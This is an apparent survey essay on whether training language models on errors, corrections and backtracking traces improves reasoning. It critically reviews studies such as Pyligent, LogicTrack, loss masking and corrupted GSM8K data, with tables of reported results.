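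A model that gets each step right with probability γ and cannot go back completes T steps with probability γᵀ, or about one in a million for γ = 0.5 and T = 20. Training on more correct solutions helps only if it raises γ, and on some problems this would take far too long. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua construct one in which the model has to find the path with the lowest total weight through a network with two possible starting points. The correct starting point depends on the parity of certain input bits (whether an odd or even number of them are set), a rule that gradient-based training needs exponentially many steps to learn. The rest of the path is easy to find, and a wrong start becomes apparent at the end, where the path has no exit.

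A model that copies correct paths therefore succeeds about half the time. With 20 such networks in a row, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. A model that can return to the start of the current network needs at most two tries per network.

The theory assumes that a model can learn two abilities from a reasonable number of examples:

- Given a correct partial solution, it proposes a correct next step with at least some fixed probability γ.
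- Given a wrong solution that has gone on long enough, it returns to the last step from which a correct solution is still possible.

Let Tmax be a length that every correct solution stays below, and let δ set the acceptable risk of failure. The model may make at most B attempts at each step:

B = ⌈log(Tmax/δ)/γ⌉

If each ability fails in at most a fraction γδ/(2Tmax) of cases, the model finds a correct solution with probability at least 1 − 4δ and backtracks at most (B − 1)(Tmax − 1) times. For γ = 0.5, Tmax = 20 and δ = 0.025, this guarantees at least 90% success with at most 247 backtracks. The average would be much lower, about one failed attempt per step. The number of attempts stays manageable because the model keeps the steps it already has right, so the attempts at each step add up instead of multiplying.

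However, the model has to be very accurate about where to return. In this example, its error rate must be no more than about 0.03%. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua relax this requirement for returns that do not go back far enough, since the model can go back again. Returns that go too far must remain rare because they discard correct work. If the model always goes back a single step, the search can still grow exponentially when an early mistake shows only much later.

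Since textbooks rarely include failed attempts, the model has to produce them. Training starts from solutions that lack only their last step. The model proposes several endings, and a checker marks each one right or wrong. The model learns to write the right endings and to backtrack from the wrong ones. The starting point then moves one step earlier, and the model uses what it has learned about finishing from later points. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua compare this to DAgger, but their method doesn't need an expert to say what to do in every situation the learner reaches.

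### How far the theory reaches

A fixed γ is a doubtful assumption for small models. *Tool Building as a Path to "Superintelligence"* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) measured γ on logic problems that get harder with every step. It fell faster than linearly with depth for small models, while the most capable models were partly robust. A falling γ weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. With reliable backtracking, the expected number of attempts is the sum of 1/γ over the steps. Without backtracking, a model must get every step right in one attempt, and the expected number is the product of 1/γ over the steps. For ten steps at γ = 0.1, that means about 100 single-step tries with backtracking and 10 billion complete attempts without it.

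The advantage over copying also depends on how many uncertain choices a problem contains. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* proves an exponential gap for a network with a single fork. The fork has W branches, each a chain of K links, and each link consists of L parallel edges. The target is at the end of one branch, and the model cannot tell which. Shortest paths contain no backtracking, so a model trained on them tends to turn around on its way back from a dead end and run into it again. It needs on the order of W·Lᴷ steps, compared with W·K for a model that learned to backtrack through reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the second model's search records also reduces the number of steps to the order of W·K.

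This gap would disappear if the clean model could start over after each dead end. Only the guess at the fork matters, so the model would need about W attempts, each a few times K steps long. Restarting works less well with 20 networks in a row, because each new attempt has to get all 20 guesses right. The case for backtracking is therefore strongest when a problem has many uncertain choices and the solver can keep the ones it has already settled.

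### Turning a failed branch into training examples

Beresnev and colleagues built a training method on this theory, which they call Pyligent. The model writes one action at a time. It can add a numbered step, finish with an answer, or backtrack to an earlier step and give a reason. Training repeats three stages as the starting point moves from the end of each known solution towards the beginning:

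1. The model trains on correct solutions, which teaches it the format and gives it some chance of proposing valid steps.
2. It continues partial solutions on its own, usually along up to five parallel branches, while a checker tests its steps.
3. It trains on the successful and failed branches from the second stage.

Suppose that a correct solution consists of steps A and E, but the model writes A, B, C and D, and D breaks a rule. The training examples then look like this:

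| Text the model sees | Text it learns to write |
|---|---|
| Problem, A | E |
| Problem, A, B, C, D | Go back to A, because D breaks a rule. |
| Problem, A, and a note that the branch starting with B failed at D | E |

The wrong steps appear only in the left column, which has the same effect as loss masking. No human has to choose the return target, because the program can identify where the attempt diverged from the correct solution.

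When the trained model backtracks, the program replaces the failed branch with a short note. The note gives the reason for the failure, the branch's first step and the step where it failed. It is meant to keep the model from repeating the mistake, which was also a risk when a program deleted wrong lines on iGSM. In Sudoku, the notes clearly raised the solve rate.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua had advised against keeping all earlier attempts in the model's context, because the context would then differ from the text the model was trained on. The short note is a compromise. Beresnev and colleagues put similar notes into the training examples so that the model learns how to continue after one.

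These are the percentages of problems solved, averaged over three runs:

| Task | Untrained model | Correct solutions only | Pyligent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden graph | 0.0 | 3.8 | 76.5 |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku, mixed difficulty | 11 | 65 | 82 |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku, hardest puzzles | 0 | 48 | 66 |
| Mixed Sudoku with written explanations | 8 | 31 | 58 |
| Hardest Sudoku with written explanations | 0 | 20 | 34 |
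| Blocksworld | 0.0 | 29.4 | 50.4 |

### Hidden graphs: errors no model can avoid

In the hidden-graph task, the model sees only the next moves in a network, so wrong turns are unavoidable. The network contains dead ends and a forbidden failure point. The model, Qwen3-0.6B, is very small and was trained on 300 problems.

Correct paths averaged five actions. The model trained only on correct paths mostly kept moving forward, writing about 24 actions per problem and backtracking only about once in every two problems. The Pyligent model wrote about 11 actions and backtracked about twice per problem. Nearly half of its backtracks returned to the exact point where the branch had gone wrong.

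When errors are unavoidable, the gain must come mainly from repairing them. The clean model's 3.8% is close to the 3.1% chance of guessing correctly between two moves five times in a row, although Beresnev and colleagues do not report how many moves a typical position offers.

In Countdown, a clean model did better when it could use the same amount of computation for several attempts. Several attempts would probably not be enough to match Pyligent here. Both models could write up to 30 actions, enough for six attempts of five actions each. If each attempt independently succeeded 3.8% of the time, six would solve 21% of the problems, and reaching Pyligent's 76.5% would take about 37.

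The result is still modest in one respect, because a few lines of code could explore these graphs systematically without any training, by trying every visible move and backtracking from dead ends. The experiment shows that a small language model can learn this routine from its own failures, and that it does not learn it from correct paths alone.

### Sudoku and Blocksworld: errors a better model could avoid

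For Sudoku, Beresnev and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 1,200 solutions and tested it on 200 puzzles. The model writes the whole grid after every move. On the mixed puzzles, the difference between 65% and 82% is about four standard errors if we treat the scores as independent.

QLoRA was enough for this gain, unlike LoRA in the iGSM experiments. This may be because the required change is simpler, since the model only has to name a step and the program restores the earlier state.

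Pyligent also gained more than any model in the Berkeley experiment, which used inserted errors on 4 × 4 puzzles. The larger gain could come from training on the model's own errors, but the two experiments also used different models, puzzles and amounts of training.

Beresnev and colleagues also tried three passes over the failed branches instead of one. The model's backtracks improved, but it usually solved fewer puzzles. It may have become worse at writing correct new steps, or more inclined to abandon good branches. Either would raise its effective error rate enough to cancel the benefit of better backtracking.

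Blocksworld is a planning task in which the model rearranges stacks of blocks, one block at a time. The training set had 3,035 problems with plans of up to 16 actions, and the 2,740 test problems included much longer plans. The abstract gives the gain as 13 points, but the reported solve rates differ by 21 points.

Little of this gain seems to come from backtracking. Pyligent solved 25.2% of the test problems when the clean model did not, but it backtracked in only a little over 11% of these successes, or about 3% of all test problems. In the rest, it reached the goal without going back, so most of the improvement must come from better planning. Training on failed branches may have taught the model which moves to avoid, but the model also received more training overall.

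Backtracking mattered more for longer plans. About half of Pyligent's successes on 28-action plans involved it, although there were few successes at that length. Backtracking is less essential in Blocksworld than in the hidden graph, because a planner can undo any legal move with another.

### Whether the two sides had equal data and help

Both models started from the same problems and correct solutions, but their training was far from equal. The clean model made three passes over the solutions. Pyligent trained on them over repeated rounds, which would be about ten for a ten-step solution, and also trained on everything it had found by exploration. The checker also added information by labelling steps that were not in the clean model's training data.

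A further Sudoku experiment reduces this imbalance. Beresnev and colleagues took the data that Pyligent had collected and trained a fresh copy of the original model on all of it at once, also for three passes. They did this for two ways of exploring, one that extends parallel branches and one that searches broadly before going deeper:

| Training | Mixed puzzles | Hardest puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions only | 65 | 48 |
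| Collected data at once, parallel branches | 69 | 56 |
| Collected data at once, broad then deep | 74 | 55 |
| Full Pyligent training, parallel branches | 82 | 66 |
| Full Pyligent training, broad then deep | 81 | 54 |

On the mixed puzzles, the collected data alone raised the solve rate by 4 or 9 points, compared with 16 or 17 for the full procedure. With only 200 puzzles, the 4-point gain could easily be chance. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from repeating exploration and training. The full procedure uses errors from the current model and gradually makes the problems harder. Both could help, but it also involved more training. On the hardest puzzles, the full procedure brought no benefit with the broad-then-deep search.

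Even training on all the collected data at once does not isolate the effect of errors, because exploration also finds new correct continuations. A better control would train on those continuations without the failed branches, using the same number of rounds and tokens. The comparisons show that the whole procedure works well, but not how much of the gain on Sudoku and Blocksworld comes from training on failed branches.

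At test time, both models had the same limit on actions, and the Pyligent model had to decide for itself when to backtrack. But the notes may have given it extra help. It is unclear from the description whether the model or the checker supplied the stated reason for a failure during testing. If the checker did, the model received information it would not have had without a checker. The clean model could rarely benefit from this, because it hardly ever backtracked.

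### A logic solver as the checker

Most problems outside puzzles and planning have no exact checker. In *LogicTrack*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to provide one for logical reasoning in ordinary language. GPT-4o-mini translates each step into formal logic, and the theorem prover Z3 tests whether the conclusion follows from the stated premises. Z3's test of the translated step is exact, but GPT-4o-mini may translate the step incorrectly.

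When a step scores too low, the reasoning model writes a new one from the same point. Hu and colleagues turned the resulting records into about 6,000 training texts: clean solutions, solutions with one correction, and solutions with several. In a correction, a backtrack marker follows the rejected step, and the verified solution continues from there. The training target included the rejected steps.

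In one output, the model has to decide whether Sally is bitter, given a long list of rules about imaginary creatures. It first concludes that she is not opaque, which is true but irrelevant. It then backtracks and replaces this step with the chain of rules that answers the question.

Training on the mixed data raised average accuracy on eight sets of problems from 55.1% to 68.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 49.6% to 63.1% for Mistral-7B, and from 66.3% to 71.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. But these gains are relative to the models before any fine-tuning, so they include any improvement from the clean solutions.

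Hu and colleagues trained a clean version of Qwen2.5-7B without backtracking traces. On all eight sets, the model trained with backtracking had a smaller share of unverified steps and a higher combined score, which weights each right answer by the share of its steps that passed the solver. They show this comparison only in a chart, and they don't report the clean version's final-answer accuracy or say whether both versions trained on the same number of texts. If they only removed the correction traces, the clean model had less training data.

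The results also show little evidence that fine-tuning taught the models to write sounder steps. The average share of unverified steps rose from 41.7% to 43.2% for Llama and from 37.9% to 46.3% for Mistral. Steps that a model wrote and then abandoned may count as unverified, so the share in its final reasoning could be lower. Even so, the higher accuracy is not good evidence that the models learned to check their own logic.

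### Two backtracks in forty problems

*Project Aletheia* (Dixit, Liang and Telang, 2026) used a checker only for the final answers. The task was Boolean satisfiability, which means setting each variable to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote solutions in which it tried a value, reported a conflict and revised its choice. Of 500 solutions, 496 ended in a valid assignment.

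Dixit and colleagues trained one version of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on these solutions and another on copies with the conflict passages removed, both for one pass with LoRA. On 40 new problems, the version trained with the conflict passages backtracked twice, and the other never backtracked. They conclude that training can transfer the mechanism of backtracking, but describe the study as a feasibility test.

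This is very weak evidence. If both versions were equally likely to backtrack, the two cases would both come from the second version about one time in four. The measure also counted a backtrack only if the answer contained a special conflict marker, which the clean training texts did not include. Dixit and colleagues reported no solve rates, so the backtracking may not have helped. In the example they print, the model sets a variable to false because the first condition requires it, finds that the second condition fails, and changes the variable to true, which breaks the first condition.

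The clean control texts may also contain unmarked errors. The code that Dixit and colleagues print removes the text from the conflict marker up to the next proposal but keeps the wrong choice before the marker.

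## Wrong steps as lessons: masking, uncorrected errors and later reinforcement learning

Dixit and colleagues' control texts may still contain wrong choices that are never corrected. Such errors make a useful control because they show what a model learns from a wrong step when no correction follows. Loss masking takes the opposite approach and trains the model only on the correction.

### Masking a wrong first answer

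Han, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, trained models on texts with up to three labelled parts: a first answer, a critique that ends in a verdict of "right" or "wrong", and a revised answer if the verdict is "wrong". In one problem, the people numbered 100 and 1000 in a line have to change places by swapping with their neighbours. The first answer is 900 swaps. The critique is that this moves only one of the two people, and the revised answer adds 899 swaps for the other, for a total of 1,799.

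Several models supplied the first answers, and teacher models wrote the critiques and revisions. The training loss has one addition to the usual formula, a mask m for each token:

loss = −Σ mⱼ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

The mask is 0 for every token of a wrong first answer and 1 for everything else. Suppose the problem is 28 ÷ 4 and the training text has five tokens, to which the model gives these made-up probabilities:

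| Token | Probability p | −log p | Mask | Part of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |
| wrong | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.69 |
| correct: | 0.80 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.51 |
| end of text | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Total | | 4.53 | | 1.53 |

Without the mask, the wrong answer would make up two-thirds of the loss. Unmasked training therefore pushes the model hardest towards the errors it was least likely to make. With the mask, training raises only the probability of the verdict and the correction, given that an 8 is already in the text.

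Removing the mask lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on all the benchmarks in the comparison, though Han and colleagues show this only in a chart. They think the model learned the faulty reasoning in the first answers. Masking made almost no difference in pretraining on iGSM, but the errors there were short and random. The first answers in Han and colleagues' data are whole solutions written by models, and probably repeat the same kinds of mistake, giving the model being trained more to copy.

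Fine-tuning alone did not work well, even with the mask. In the table below, accuracy is the average over eight benchmarks. The last three columns show what share of its own wrong answers each model rejected, calculated from the precision, recall and accuracy that Han and colleagues report for 500 MATH problems.

| Model | Accuracy before | After SFT | After reinforcement learning | Errors rejected before | After SFT | After first stage of reinforcement learning |
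|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6 | 39.2 | 48.0 | 28% | 24% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.1 | 26.5 | 39.8 | 26% | 8% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.7 | 29.2 | 34.3 | 58% | 18% | 67% |

Both Qwen models did worse after SFT than before it, although about two-thirds of the smaller model's drop comes from one set of science questions. All three models also became less likely to reject their own errors. They accepted about 99% of their correct answers, so they seem to have learned to approve most of what they wrote. The figures for the fine-tuned models probably leave out some responses, because they imply more correct first answers than the models' overall scores allow. The first stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct first answers and correct judgments of the model's current work, then raised the share of rejected errors to around 60% or more.

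After both stages of reinforcement learning, the models scored 0.8 to 1.3 points higher than versions given SFT on correct solutions from Qwen3-32B and then ordinary reinforcement learning. Those solutions were long reasoning traces that may contain corrections, so this is not a comparison with error-free data.

Other work also finds that masked corrections can teach a model to attempt repairs without making it better at them. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B on masked self-corrections mixed with ordinary answers. The researchers then disturbed the model's internal activations while it wrote, adjusting the strength so that the first attempt was equally hard for every version of the model. Versions trained on data with more corrections tried again more often but did not succeed more often. The researchers tested only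 one training recipe and caution that another might do better.

*AskToAct* (2025) describes the same precaution for models that use software tools, with special markers around each error to show which tokens to mask. The Berkeley researchers also masked the errors they inserted, but their models still repaired few of the errors they made themselves. Masking can keep a model from learning to write errors, but the model has to learn separately how to find them.

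### Training on wrong answers with no repair

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, trained models to write whole solutions that end in a wrong answer. Gemma-2-27B wrote 64 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers picked one with a right answer and one with a wrong answer where both existed. They compared these with the human-written solutions that come with the benchmarks. Besides MATH and GSM8K, they used Countdown, which has no human solutions, and MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks. The table gives the highest accuracy that each model reached during training, in percent:

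| Task and model | Human solutions | Model-written, right answer | Model-written, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 23 | 19 |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 22 | 23 |
| MATH, Gemma-2-9B | 30 | 34 | 32 |
| GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B | 29 | 38 | 40 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 58 | 59 |
| MBPP, Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 29 | 26 |
| MBPP, Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 49 | 43 |
| MBPP, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 47 | 45 |
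| Countdown, Gemma-2-2B | – | 36 | 16 |
| Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B | – | 38 | 21 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 34 | 18 |

Solutions with wrong answers beat human solutions in every row that has both. (Qwen2.5-1.5B is missing from the MATH and GSM8K rows because it already did well on both and gained little from any of the data.)

The MATH results are weak evidence because the test has only 500 problems, and the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Reporting the best score in each run adds to the uncertainty. Llama's average MATH score over the whole run was 15% when trained on the wrong answers and 17% when trained on the human solutions, the reverse of the order in the table.

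The GSM8K gaps of 11 and 20 points are far too large to be chance. But each GSM8K training set held only 594 solutions, and Llama had already scored 39% without training when its prompt included four worked examples. Training on the human solutions did no better than that prompt, while training on the wrong solutions raised the score to 59%. The wrong solutions probably drew out ability that the model already had, since they can hardly have taught it much new mathematics.

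Right answers roughly doubled the scores on Countdown. A Countdown solution has to hit the target exactly, so a wrong one contains less worth copying. Even so, all three models scored 5 to 10 points higher after training on wrong solutions than they had with four examples in the prompt.

### Closeness to the model's own style

Chandra and colleagues think the wrong solutions did better than the human ones because they were closer to how the student model writes. At the start of training on MATH, Gemma-2-2B had an average loss of 0.86 on the human solutions, compared with 0.57 on Gemma-2-27B's right solutions and 0.58 on its wrong ones.

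To test this, they had Gemma-2-27B paraphrase the human solutions without changing the mathematics. On MATH, accuracy rose from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B. Gemma-2-9B did better with the paraphrases than with any other data. All three models also improved on the programming tasks.

It is less clear that closeness to the model's style caused these gains. The paraphrases lowered perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to the model, by only 3%, from 4.00 to 3.87. In the printed example, about a random point in a square, the paraphrase states the formula for the area of a circle and ends with the exact closing sentence that the prompt asks for, while the human solution does neither. More explicit steps and a consistent format could account for part of the improvement.

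### How wrong the wrong solutions were

Chandra and colleagues' other explanation is that a solution with a wrong answer can still be mostly right. One of their problems is to count the integers between 100 and 200 that leave the same remainder when divided by 6 and by 8. The wrong solution correctly writes each such number as 24k + r, with r from 0 to 5, and sets the right bounds. It then misses one case and answers 24 instead of 25, but a model trained on it still learns a sound method.

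A solution can also reach the right answer through wrong steps. In another problem, the task is to count the ways to choose four courses that include English and at least one of two mathematics courses. One solution counts the same case three times and leaves out the others, but still gets the right answer, 9.

Chandra and colleagues checked 40 solutions by hand, half written by Gemma-2-27B and half by Qwen2.5-14B, but nobody counted the right steps across the whole dataset. Of the 20 solutions with wrong answers, 13 had only minor problems. Six of the 20 with right answers had faulty reasoning. With a sample this small, the true share of wrong solutions with only minor problems could be from about 43% to 82%.

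*Learning from Mistakes* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-14B improved on a broader range of tasks after SFT on mathematics solutions with wrong answers than after SFT on solutions with right answers. The same caution applies here, because a wrong final answer does not mean that the steps were wrong.

### Making solutions steadily worse

Chandra and colleagues also asked Gemma-2-27B for completely flawed solutions. In one, 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade, and the question is how many lemons 4 gallons need. The solution multiplies the ratio by the square root of 24, later divides by the cube root of 4, and answers 9.26 instead of 3. The researchers mixed texts of this kind with right solutions in different proportions, trained Gemma-2-2B on each mixture and tested it on MATH:

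| Share of flawed solutions | Loss at the start of training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 23% |
| 25% | 0.55 | 18% |
| 50% | 0.59 | 14% |
| 75% | 0.58 | 12% |
| 100% | 0.59 | 8% |

The starting loss is nearly the same in every row, so by Chandra and colleagues' own measure, all five datasets were about equally close to the model's style. Accuracy still fell by 15 points, and in the 100% row it was below the 12% that the model scored without any training or examples, so correctness matters a great deal when style is equal. They emphasise that the model tolerated the first quarter, where its 18% accuracy was about as good as after training on human solutions. Their claim that closeness matters as much as correctness, or more, holds only for solutions whose steps are mostly sound.

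### Six types of error at ten levels

A program can control errors more precisely than a language model asked to make mistakes. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) sorted 601 wrong solutions from OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, into types. Six types covered 93.5% of them. They then used a program to insert errors of these types into 6,913 GSM8K training solutions and recalculate the later steps from the wrong value.

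In one of these problems, two-thirds of a class have brown eyes, half of the students with brown eyes have black hair, and 6 students have both. The right solution is 6 × 2 = 12, then 12 × 3/2 = 18 students. The six corrupted versions are:

| Type of error | Changed step | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation error | 6 × 2 = 10.4 | 15.6 |
| Invented number | 8 × 2 = 16 | 24 |
| Wrong operation | 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 | 72 |
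| Wrong quantity | 2 × 3/2 = 3 | 3 |
| Added step | 6 × 2 × 6 = 72 | 108 |
| Missing step | 12 × 3 = 36 | 36 |

Misra and colleagues put the error in either the first or the last equation, and corrupted between 10% and 100% of the solutions in steps of 10%. They also varied whether the worked steps, the final answer or both were wrong. Together with one clean dataset, this gave 361 versions of the training data, and they trained a separate model on each.

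Misra and colleagues counted a problem as solved if at least one of two attempts gave the right final answer. The clean model solved 43.6% of the test problems. Averaged over all types of error, accuracy fell steadily as the share of corrupted solutions grew, by an average of about 3 points for each additional tenth of the data, and reached 13.8% when every solution was corrupted. They report no level of corruption at which accuracy suddenly collapsed. In the worst of the 360 corrupted versions, the model solved almost none of the problems.

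Errors in the first equation did more harm than errors in the last, perhaps because more of the solution depends on the first. Invented numbers did the least harm of the six error types.

The worst combination was right steps with a wrong final answer, followed by both wrong, and then wrong steps with a right final answer. This order is probably partly due to the scoring, which counted only the final answer. A model that learns to reason correctly and then write an unrelated number scores zero, whereas one trained on wrong steps with right answers still practises giving right answers. The ranking therefore shows which errors harm final answers most, and it could be different for the quality of the reasoning.

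### How much reinforcement learning restores

Misra and colleagues then gave every model the same reinforcement learning on the original GSM8K problems. The model that had started from clean solutions reached 60.7%. The models that had started from corrupted solutions scored nearly as high, with the worst 1.8 points behind. The correlation between accuracy after SFT and accuracy after reinforcement learning was close to zero.

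SFT still mattered, because reinforcement learning without any SFT reached only 35.0%. To find out what SFT contributed, the researchers made very short training texts that contained little beyond the expected layout. In one, the solution gives 26 as the sum of 655 and 115. After SFT on eight such texts with nonsensical arithmetic, reinforcement learning brought the model to 69.3%, well above the result with thousands of correct solutions. Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches the form of a solution and reinforcement learning teaches the reasoning.

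Formatting may explain part of this effect. The scoring accepted only answers in an exact format, and the model without SFT wrote poorly formatted solutions. When each model had 32 attempts per problem, the one without SFT solved 80.1% of the problems, and no other starting point beat it by as much as 10 points. It could evidently reach many of the right answers, but not reliably.

The comparison among the short texts is also less certain than the main result. Training on eight texts with correct sums led to 60.9%, over 8 points below the score for eight with wrong sums. There is no obvious reason why wrong sums would teach more, so results with so few examples probably vary a good deal between runs. But larger sets of short texts beat all 361 GSM8K versions, whether their sums were right or wrong. Misra and colleagues suggest that long SFT on full solutions narrows what the model later tries.

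"Unlearns" in the title goes beyond what the study measured. It reports final answers, but did not measure whether the six types of error had disappeared from the reasoning. It also covers only one small model and one set of school problems, 22% of which the untrained model already solved at the first attempt. Priming with wrong answers also worked on Countdown, but in both tasks a program can check every answer. Reinforcement learning cannot repair the damage this way when nobody can tell right answers from wrong ones.

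### Learning to correct less

SFT can also change how often a model reconsiders its work, even when every training solution ends in the right answer. Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that already backtracked often. They fine-tuned one copy on right-answer solutions by Qwen3-30B-A3B and trained another by reinforcement learning. To count backtracks, they searched 8,000 solutions per model for phrases such as "Wait, no":

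| Model | Accuracy | Tokens per solution | Backtracks per solution | Backtracks in right solutions | Backtracks in wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.4% | 7,148 | 24.2 | 12.9 | 31.4 |
| After SFT | 58.4% | 8,361 | 14.4 | 10.4 | 19.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 54.1% | 7,136 | 23.9 | 20.6 | 27.7 |

SFT made the solutions 17% longer but cut the number of backtracks by 40%. Woodward and colleagues attribute the extra length to imitation of the teacher. Some of the drop in backtracking could also be a change of wording, because a model that adopts the teacher's phrases may correct itself in words the search does not cover.

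Greater accuracy cannot explain the whole drop in backtracking, since the fine-tuned model also backtracked less in its wrong solutions, where a successful correction would have helped most. But the gain on these problems does not seem to have depended on backtracking. On problems people wrote for textbooks and courses, the fine-tuned model improved only from 8.8% to 10.1%, while the model trained by reinforcement learning reached 14.4%.

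Reinforcement learning left the total number of backtracks almost unchanged but raised the number in correct solutions from 12.9 to 20.6. Woodward and colleagues take this as a sign that the model corrects itself more productively. But the model may just be solving harder problems, on which it already backtracked often before this training but got the wrong answer.

### When a model copies a wrong step

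How often an error occurs matters less than whether it is the same error each time. On iGSM, models that picked the most probable text mostly avoided the random errors, because each was individually unlikely. A consistent error can be the most probable continuation, as with the dead ends in the Countdown search records.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) supports this account with experiments on small models whose training text was half right and half wrong. When all the wrong answers followed one consistent false rule, models of four sizes preferred the right answer in only 44% to 49% of pairs. With more competing false rules, the smallest model's preference for the right answer over any one wrong answer rose by 43 points. But the right answers' share of the total probability did not rise, because the same probability of error was now divided among more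 wrong answers.

This may be why invented numbers did the least harm in the GSM8K experiment, where the program drew them at random from 1 to 1,000. Wrong operations were much more consistent, because the program always swapped addition with subtraction and multiplication with division. Consistency cannot fully explain the difference, however, since the calculation errors were also random and did more harm than the invented numbers.

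Correcting an error changes what the model learns from it. On iGSM, training on solutions with as many errors as correct lines raised accuracy when each error was retracted immediately. On GSM8K and MATH, training with an uncorrected error in every solution ruined accuracy. After a correction, the later steps and the answer are right, so the error is the only wrong thing the model can copy. The correction has to come soon after the error. When Pan and colleagues left the whole wrong solution in their correction traces, the model did worse on MATH than with clean solutions.

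These comparisons involve different models and tasks, and none of the studies tested the same errors with and without a repair at every level of corruption. Misra and colleagues' program could easily produce the repaired versions by adding a short retraction and the original equation after each corrupted one, then continuing with the right values. If accuracy no longer fell as the share of corrupted solutions grew, the harm would have come from leaving the errors uncorrected, and masking them would add little. If it still fell, the model would be copying errors despite the repairs. Running reinforcement learning afterwards would show whether SFT data with repairs gives reinforcement learning a better start than the eight nonsensical sums did.
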